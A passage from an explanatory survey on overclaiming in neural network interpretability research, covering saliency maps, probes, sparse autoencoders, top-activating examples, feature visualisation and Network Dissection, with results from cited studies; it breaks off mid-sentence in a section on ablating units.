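# Recurring sources of overclaiming in neural network interpretability research

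## What do interpretability researchers claim, and when is a claim too strong?

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network computes an output from an input using a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts on example data until the outputs are right often enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. An image model can do well on tests while relying on an odd mechanism, such as recognising a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it.

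Since the 2010s, researchers have proposed many methods for looking inside neural networks. They presented several of these as ways to show how a network works, but later tests found that the methods showed less. Researchers overclaim when their measurements don't support what they assert, even though the measurements can be sound and the assertion may turn out to be true.

### The methods

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces the output, such as the probability that an image shows a dog or that a particular word comes next in a text. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the network's activations. A unit is any single component whose activation a researcher can read, such as a neuron or a channel in an image network. A channel produces a grid of activations,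 one for each region of the image.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a popular method that uses the gradient. For each pixel xᵢ, it computes ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how steeply the score S for the correct class changes when that pixel changes slightly. The pixels with the steepest gradients appear brightest. The map applies only to the exact input it was computed for, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

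Other researchers attach concept labels to units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran image networks on pictures labelled with more than a thousand visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of its activations and measured how much the regions where these occurred overlapped with the regions labelled "lamp", "leg" and so on. They gave the unit the label with the best overlap if the shared area was more than 4 per cent of the area the two regions covered together.

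To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as being in the past tense, then collects the network's activations on sentences with and without it, and trains a small classifier to predict from the activations alone whether a sentence has the property. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property.

When a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes a word, its attention heads compute weights that set how much information to draw from each of the other words available to it. Researchers can get these weights without extra computation, and many read a large weight as a sign that the word mattered to the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) noted that people had treated attention as inherently interpretable until several 2019 papers cast doubt on this.

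Single units turned out to be awkward objects of study, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are one response to this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the list of activations at some layer, dⱼ is the j-th direction in the dictionary, and zⱼ is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes both the difference between x and its reconstruction and the size of the zⱼ. The second penalty makes most of the zⱼ zero on any one input. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and often read it as one concept, although neither penalty measures whether a latent matches a concept.

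A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find it, they intervene on components and include those that change the behaviour when altered. Ablation switches a component off or replaces its activation with an average, while activation patching replaces the activation with one recorded on a different input.

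### Four strengths of claim

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" with high confidence, and the saliency map for this output is brightest over the ears. A researcher could make any of four claims about this result, each stronger than the last.

The descriptive claim is that this method gave the ear pixels the highest scores on this photograph, and the map is enough evidence for that. A slightly broader descriptive claim, that maps for dog photographs usually highlight the ears, requires counting how often they do so in a sample of maps that nobody chose for their appearance.

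A predictive claim extends the finding to cases nobody has examined yet, such as a claim that the classifier will be less confident about dogs whose ears are out of view. To test it, the researcher states the prediction, then collects new photographs and checks whether the prediction is more accurate than a guess made without the map. Even if it is, the ears may not be the reason, because photographs that show both ears usually also show the dog's face from the front, and the classifier could be responding to the eyes and muzzle.

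The claim that the ears themselves raise the score for "dog" is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. The researcher covers the ears, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged and measures how far the score falls, then covers patches of the same size elsewhere on the dog for comparison. A larger fall for the ears supports the claim for these photographs and this way of covering, but it doesn't show how the network computes the score from the pixels.

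A mechanistic claim describes how a network gets from input to output, for example that it recognises dogs by means of an ear detector. To support this claim, a researcher has to find units that respond to ears, trace their influence on the output, and show that altering them has the effects the account predicts. The researcher also has to rule out rival accounts. If the network still recognises dogs by fur texture when the ear units are off, the ear detector is only one of several ways it does so, and "the network recognises dogs by their ears" is too strong.

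Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a coarser scale, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. It has three rungs: association, intervention, and the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next rung up. Description and prediction are both on the bottom rung. Joshi and colleagues place mechanistic language on the top rung, because calling a component necessary means saying what the output would have been without it.

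Their worked example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can tell from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the researcher may write that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations produces refusals, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions tested but has not yet found the refusal mechanism.

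In practice, the verb often determines which rung a claim is on. "Correlates with" and "predicts" suit the bottom rung, and "affects" and "mediates" suit the middle one. Joshi and colleagues score a claim as top-rung if it uses "encodes", "represents" or "computes", or the definite article in "the circuit". This reading is strict, and they concede that researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean only "is decodable from".

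### Faithfulness, plausibility and five recurring faults

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. The map of the dog's ears is plausible because people find ears a sensible thing to look at, and it would be plausible whatever the network was computing.

To show that an explanation can be useful without reflecting a model's reasoning, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about cases such as a judge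 who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In such cases, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

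Five faults recur in the history of the field, and each lets researchers make a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The first is showing selected examples, so that readers cannot tell a typical result from a lucky one. The second is accepting an explanation because it looks right, which tests only its plausibility. The third is leaving out the baseline, which is the same analysis run on an untrained network or with a random ranking or direction. Without it, researchers cannot say how much of the result comes from what the network learned. The fourth is working without ground truth, a right answer known independently of the method, so that a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. The fifth is checking a finding only on the data where it was made, then stating it as a fact about the network in general.

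### Early warnings

Critics inside the field noticed much of this early. When Lipton surveyed the literature in 2016, he found papers that called their models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than having an agreed definition that no one had written down, and that claims made with it therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". Some papers used it to mean transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model afterwards but may not show how it works. Lipton recommended that anyone who calls a model interpretable specify a definition, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations state their purpose and show that they serve it. He added that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones that sound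 right.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two ways researchers evaluated interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable and then optimised within that type. Both approaches, they wrote, rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this notion, since explanations for people should make sense to people, but it cannot settle which of two methods is better.

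"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposed three kinds of test. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity. It is the cheapest of the three, and it is most appropriate once someone has validated the proxy with people. The paper's general rule is that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, which is close to a definition of not overclaiming.

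In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attribute misleading conclusions from saliency maps and single-neuron studies to untested intuition. They open with an example from statistics. A one-dimensional bell curve has most of its mass near the centre, but in thousands of dimensions nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell away from the centre, which few people would expect. Neural networks are also high-dimensional, so intuitions about them may be just as wrong.

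Leavitt and Morcos listed five impediments to interpretability research. The main one was that researchers seldom stated falsifiable hypotheses. Striking visualisations also gave people a feeling of understanding, whether or not they depicted the phenomenon faithfully. Researchers did not verify their methods, for instance by establishing that the neuron property they studied affected the network's behaviour. They rarely quantified their results and instead inspected pictures one at a time, which left them free to find what they expected. Finally, many methods were meant to inform people, but few studies ran controlled experiments to test whether people learned anything from them.

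They also showed how to make an untestable hypothesis testable. No experiment can refute the hypothesis that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, since "foundation" could mean almost anything. Their stronger version predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. The alternative is that the network spreads its information about curves over many neurons, in which case removing the combined direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

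It is hard to measure how far researchers have since brought their wording into line with their evidence, but Joshi and colleagues tried in a pilot study. They compared the rung of the method with the rung of the wording for 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching experiment reported as the discovery of "the circuit"; 12.4 per cent of all claims were two rungs too high, as when a probe's accuracy became a statement about what the model "encodes". The rate was practically the same in the abstracts and the body of the papers, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the mismatch.

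The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the claims under human oversight, and when the same model repeated the job in an automated pipeline, it produced a rate of 41.9 per cent. The original figure drops to 47 per cent if claims whose only fault is a conventional verb or a definite article are not counted as too strong. The coding ignored hedges, so a claim with "may encode" received the same rung as one with "encodes". These results suggest that somewhere between two fifths and a little over half of the claims in a hand-picked sample invite a stronger reading than their methods support.

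Joshi and colleagues connect the problem to identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions those claims depend on. Neither proposal treats strong wording as proof of a weak result. One paper in the pilot study claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which is well above what its methods support on the three-rung scale, but several independent groups have replicated the finding.

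## Do the inputs that excite a unit most show what it does?

Researchers often guess what a unit does from its top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which its activation is highest. They run the dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every input, and read the top ten or so. If nine of the ten are questions about song lyrics, the unit appears to detect such questions. The procedure needs no labels or further training, and it works equally well for a neuron, a channel or a latent.

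Looking only at the top inputs also discards nearly everything the researcher has measured. Ten sentences from a corpus of 164,246 are 0.006 per cent of the data. The top ten would look the same if the unit also responded to recipes at 70 per cent of its maximum, or if it stayed inactive on most questions about lyrics. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the problem in terms of recall, which is the share of the activating inputs that fit a description. Someone who reads only strongly activating inputs measures only recall, and a description as empty as "sentences in English" could get a perfect score.

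### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the procedure can mislead badly. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence, which are commonly used to summarise the whole sentence. They treated each position in this list of numbers as a neuron.

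Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same model on different corpora and found that the sentences that most excited neuron 221 had a different pattern in each of three. In a corpus of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they opened with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear interpretation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

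To find out how general this was, they added a fourth corpus of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences, for a total of 624,712, and set up an annotation experiment with two controls. A neuron's activation is the dot product ⟨x, v⟩ of the sentence's 768 numbers x with a direction v that has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The first control replaced v with a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons. The second replaced the ten top-activating sentences with ten drawn at random. Two annotators looked at each set of ten and noted any pattern that at least three sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

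| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators agreed on a pattern in few of the random sets of sentences, so the patterns they found in the top-activating sentences were real. But the top-activating sentences for random directions had just as much in common, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no reason to think that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the network. The patterns also varied between corpora, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

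The samples are small, and as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the paper reports no confidence intervals. Standard 95 per cent intervals calculated from the counts are about 61 to 91 per cent for neurons and 66 to 91 per cent for random directions. Neurons could therefore be somewhat more or somewhat less interpretable than random directions without this experiment detecting it. But the gap between both of them and the random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

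### Why a random direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, the first of which is differences between the corpora. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers that represent the sentence in BERT. The four corpora therefore occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space, and the sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along it in another.

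This explains why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. The second source is that BERT places sentences with similar content close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction may therefore fall in one such cluster and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

To test this, the team compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, and the difference was not significant in two of the four corpora taken separately. These results are rather weak support for the paper's conclusion that the patterns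 come "primarily" from local clustering.

A few odd sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten of 56 neurons, and the 1 per cent of Quora sentences that lie furthest from the rest fill 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1 per cent, and even the most distant 10 per cent, so outliers cannot fully explain it.

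The third source is the annotators, who varied in how many patterns they found. Two of the six averaged fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction, while another averaged 1.6 (40 patterns in 25 directions). Some of the patterns may therefore reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. The paper distinguishes three ways the model could represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only in the region where a particular corpus lies. A local concept is a cluster, with no direction along which it increases. Finding that the ten top sentences are all about mathematics doesn't show which of the three kinds of concept the model has.

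To look for directions that correspond to concepts, the team sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell consistently from the lowest group to the highest for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a consistent trend in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce. The words involved most often were mainly function words such as "can", "is" and "was". BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but the evidence for them comes from the whole range of activations, and they look little like the topics that annotators read into the top ten inputs.

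### Neurons that promote one word

The annotated neurons were chosen at random, and other neurons may be more consistent. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that this is likely for next-token neurons, which raise the probability of a particular next word. To find these neurons, they scored each neuron by the largest dot product between its output weights and the vector of any token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model, they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers.

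They then ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and took the 20 that activated each neuron most. For 50 of these sets, they tabulated which parts of the Pile the passages came from. Every set drew on more than one part, most often four. They suggest that their approach "may avoid this illusion", both because of this variety and because a next-token neuron should promote its word whatever the context.

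The weights are stronger evidence than the variety of the passages, because they give a reason to expect a certain behaviour before anyone has looked at an example. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the conflicting meanings by ranking sentences separately within each corpus. Neo and colleagues ranked everything together, so their top 20 could miss a neuron behaving quite differently on legal text, for example, if its activations there were a little lower. They concede that they studied only the maximum range, and that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

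A neuron's output can also stay the same while the inputs that excite it vary. One neuron promotes the word "number" both in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and in phrases about mobile or passport numbers, but a different attention head activates it in each case. Knowing which word a neuron promotes does not provide a simple description of the inputs that excite it. GPT-4's descriptions of the contexts in which a given head activated its neuron scored 0.575 on average in the main experiment, where guessing would score about 0.5.

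### Images made to excite a unit

A channel whose top images all show dogs' faces might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, because the two occur together in real photographs. Image researchers therefore tried to generate an input that strongly excites the unit instead of searching a dataset for one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation, using the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel. If only the eyes matter, the finished image should contain eyes and no face. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that a dataset may not include the things a neuron responds to most.

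For some units, the results are persuasive. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) optimised inputs to excite certain neurons and got images of curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. They take this as strong evidence that these neurons do not respond about equally to several unrelated things, but they also ask whether such extreme stimuli are representative.

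Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár in which the optimal input is not representative. If a neuron responds to random static, a search for its optimal input may produce a plain grey square. Uniform grey is the average of all static, but almost no sample lies near that average, as with the high-dimensional bell curve. A researcher who saw only the grey square would have no reason to guess that the neuron responds to static.

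Researchers can measure whether real visualisations help people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did so in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people reference images for a channel in InceptionV1, an image network, and asked which of two new photographs would also excite the channel strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references, 92 per cent with natural photographs, and close to 50 per cent with no references. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the comparable scores were 72 per cent with synthetic references and 91 per cent with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better.

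The same study tested whether published visualisations make the method look better than it is because researchers pick the clearest ones. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

These scores show only that top-activating photographs help people recognise other extreme examples, because one of the two test photographs came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Borowski and colleagues designed the task this way to measure the best possible performance, and they warn that the result may not hold for less extreme images.

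Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later ran a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly excited a unit and made two copies of each, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Anyone who knew which part of the picture the unit responded to should have found this easy.

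Each of the five conditions had 50 crowdworkers. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67 per cent of the time, those who saw natural photographs or other kinds of reference 66 to 67 per cent, and those who saw no references 60 per cent. Two simple rules that ignore the unit each scored 63 per cent: always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible, and always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied patch. People with reference images of any kind thus scored about four percentage points higher than either rule.

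Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so careless crowdworkers do not explain the low scores. The square may be part of the problem, because its size and shape were fixed and it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy also varied widely between units, and a few were fairly easy to predict.

The condition without references proved essential in a pilot for a later version of this task. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that one way of placing the squares let people answer 83 per cent of the trials correctly without seeing any visualisation. If there had been no control group, researchers could have mistaken that figure for a success of the method. Researchers also can't count on better networks to make units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone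 Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared vision models in extensive human experiments and found no benefit from larger models, more data, or a different architecture or training scheme.

Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit into a network that made its visualisations show whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while the network classified photographs as accurately as before. Nobody builds such circuits into ordinary networks, so this shows only that visualisations can fail to reflect how a network processes photographs. Their finding that synthetic images and natural photographs take largely different paths through a network is more worrying for everyday use, because it makes the synthetic images a doubtful guide to how the network processes photographs. The synthetic images can also depend on the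 method used to make them. For one neuron in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), they varied drastically from one method to another, and the four real images that excited the neuron most had mixed content.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised an input vector for each of 924 neurons in the language model BERT, without requiring the vector to match a real word. The optimised vectors produced a mean activation of 42.5. The real word that excited each neuron most produced a mean of 1.3, about 3 per cent as much. The optimised vectors were not close to any word in meaning. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that interpreting a neuron through its most activating word is unfaithful.

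That conclusion depends on what the explanation is for. In use, BERT receives only real words, so a neuron's response to a vector that no text can produce may tell us little about what the neuron does. Longer inputs might also excite a neuron more than a single word does. Still, the experiment shows that a unit's highest activation in a dataset can be far below its maximum possible activation, so which inputs excite it most depends on where the researcher looks.

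### Sampling the rest of the range

In 2025 and 2026, several teams began to include examples from lower in the activation range, mostly for the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of image patches and their activations, from 0 to 10, and asks it to explain the pattern. One of its examples lists a blue and white sky and a green leaf at 6, a field of grass at 5 and a bird's feathers at 3. The explanation has to account for the feathers, which a list of the top patches would have left out.

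Other teams test latents without a written explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divides a latent's activations into ten bands by strength and takes four examples from one band chosen at random. It adds an intruder, an example on which the latent is inactive, and asks a language model to find it. A model that guessed would be right 20 per cent of the time. Because all four real examples come from the same band, the test can show whether a latent that is easy to interpret from its strongest activations becomes harder to interpret at weaker ones.

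*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, with six trials in every band that has enough examples. It counts a latent as interpretable if the intruder is found in at least half the trials. Only 61 of the 141 latents in the main sample met even a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above chance. The sample came from a limited range of activation frequencies, so the proportion may not hold for the model's other latents.

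The intruder test can also give a high average score to a latent that no single description fits. A latent that responded to song titles at full strength and to dates at half strength could pass in both bands, because the examples within each would belong together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that a latent may have several patterns of activation, and that the description usually reflects whichever one dominates the top examples. Something similar may have happened to a latent in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, but which GPT-4o described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Circuit Insights* deals with multiple patterns more directly than the intruder test does, by sampling the whole distribution and then grouping the examples by the circuit that produced the activation, so that each pattern can have its own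 description.

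## Does a label that fits a unit say what the unit represents?

A short label is easier to use than a page of examples, and researchers can test it on data they didn't use to choose it. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which automatically labels the units of an image network. More recently, researchers have used language models to label hundreds of thousands of units in other language models. Both kinds of label come with a score, but a high score means only that the label did well on one particular test.

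### How Network Dissection chooses a label

The method needs a vocabulary of labelled concepts, so Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can belong to several concepts, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with 38 images for the average scene category and 59,250 for the average colour.

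To pick out a unit's strongest activations, the researchers set a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. Because the unit's grid of activations is coarser than the image, they stretch it to the image's size and mark every pixel where the value reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, M, which is empty for any image where the unit stays below the threshold. The annotations supply a second mask, L, for each concept. Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well the two agree across all images:

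IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose that a unit's mask and the mask for "lamp" each contain 1,000 pixels, and that they share 77. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, so the IoU is 77/1,923, or just over 0.04. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 92 per cent of its highlighted pixels lie outside any lamp and it misses 92 per cent of the lamp pixels.

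That overlap is small but well above chance. If lamps covered 0.5 per cent of the total image area, a randomly placed mask of 1,000 pixels would have about 5 on a lamp. An IoU of 0.04 can also describe a much better match. If all 1,000 pixels in a unit's mask lay on sky, and the sky covered 25,000 pixels, the IoU would again be 0.04. The score would be low because the threshold keeps the mask small, so it leaves out most of the sky. The IoU alone therefore doesn't show whether a unit's strongest responses usually fall on the concept.

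A unit can also be informative despite a low IoU. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a unit whose IoU with airplanes was only 0.09. They used its peak activation to separate airplanes from other objects in photographs the network had not seen in training. The accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. In this version of the method, a second network drew the airplane masks, and its mean IoU on objects was 0.234, so errors in the masks may explain part of the poor overlap.

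Even so, "airplane detector" would overstate what the unit does. If the unit were wrong 14.4 per cent of the time on both groups, then from 1,000 photographs, 10 of them showing airplanes, it would pick out about 9 with airplanes and 143 without.

### The best of 1,197 candidates

The method compares each unit with 1,197 concepts and keeps only the best match. If each concept had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold by accident, a unit would have a 70 per cent chance of matching at least one. Keeping only the best match also leaves out other concepts the unit responds to. One unit in GoogLeNet, an image network, responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets, but each can have only one label.

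Bau and colleagues used a random baseline to test whether chance matches could explain the labels. They took the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an older image network that they had trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation to the layer's activations. This replaced the units with 256 random mixtures of units. The rest of the network can undo the rotation before using the activations, so the network's answers stay the same. Each mixture was compared with the same 1,197 candidate labels as the original units, but the mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts.

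Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of directions that matched a concept fell in both. They then retrained the upper layers of a rotated network, which reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent without rotation. So the rotated activations were about as useful for the task as the original ones, even though far fewer of their directions matched a concept.

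This is strong evidence that the units of these networks line up with Broden's concepts better than arbitrary directions do. It doesn't show that any single label is correct, since the rotated layer still matched about a fifth as many concepts. The result contrasts with the BERT illusion, in which the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. The networks differ, but the measurement method may matter too. One random mixture in AlexNet, for example, had top images that consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

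An untrained network would be another useful baseline. Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights, but they don't say in the text how many of its units received labels. They report that detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, which suggests that such labels depend on training.

### When the right word is missing

Network Dissection can't find a concept that Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. They also point out that a unit might detect something narrower than any concept in Broden, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and score too low on "chair" to get a label. The method would also miss a concept that several units represent jointly.

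In other cases, the method gives the unit the closest word available. People described one AlexNet unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as detecting windows, and the method labelled it "chequered".

Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the labels without telling them whether each one came from a person or from the method. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The test covered only units that people had already found interpretable, and the judges saw only the fifteen image patches that activated each unit most. Their approval therefore shows only that a label fits the unit's strongest responses.

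The label that best fits a unit can change when weaker activations are included. At the standard threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold, the best match for both was the colour brown. Neither label is simply wrong for the second unit, because "horse" describes what activates it most strongly and "brown" describes more of what it responds to.

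### Another dataset, another label

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the same neurons twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. The neurons came from a ResNet18, another image network, trained to recognise scenes. In its second-to-last layer, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold with both datasets. Roughly half of them received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

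| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU in ADE20k | IoU in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | television | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the labels for neurons 9 and 318 as similar, so near-synonyms did not inflate the total. They also considered whether the other neurons might respond to both concepts. Only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both, so this doesn't seem to be the usual explanation.

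The threshold probably contributes, because Network Dissection sets it separately for each dataset so that 0.5 per cent of positions always pass, even if nothing in the dataset activates the neuron strongly. Neuron 239 may respond to some shape or texture that is common on horses in Pascal and on pool tables in ADE20k, and neither label would describe it. The two datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

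The problem extends beyond single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained classifiers to find the direction in the network's activations that best predicts each of 32 concepts. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. A direction can therefore predict "box" well on one dataset without being the network's only direction for boxes, or even its main one.

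Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a labelled dataset that resembles the network's training data. A label from such a dataset is more likely to describe the unit in normal use, though the label still depends on which concepts people annotated.

They also question whether networks build their answers from the concepts that appear in explanations. In one experiment, the explanation for "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself. If the network can recognise a bathroom more easily than a bathtub, it may not use a bathtub detector to recognise bathrooms. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured difficulty with a different network from the one they were explaining.

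### Does the network use its labelled units?

A unit could match a concept very well and still have no effect on the output. The obvious test is to switch it off. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with units that respond selectively to one class of image. They measured selectivity as

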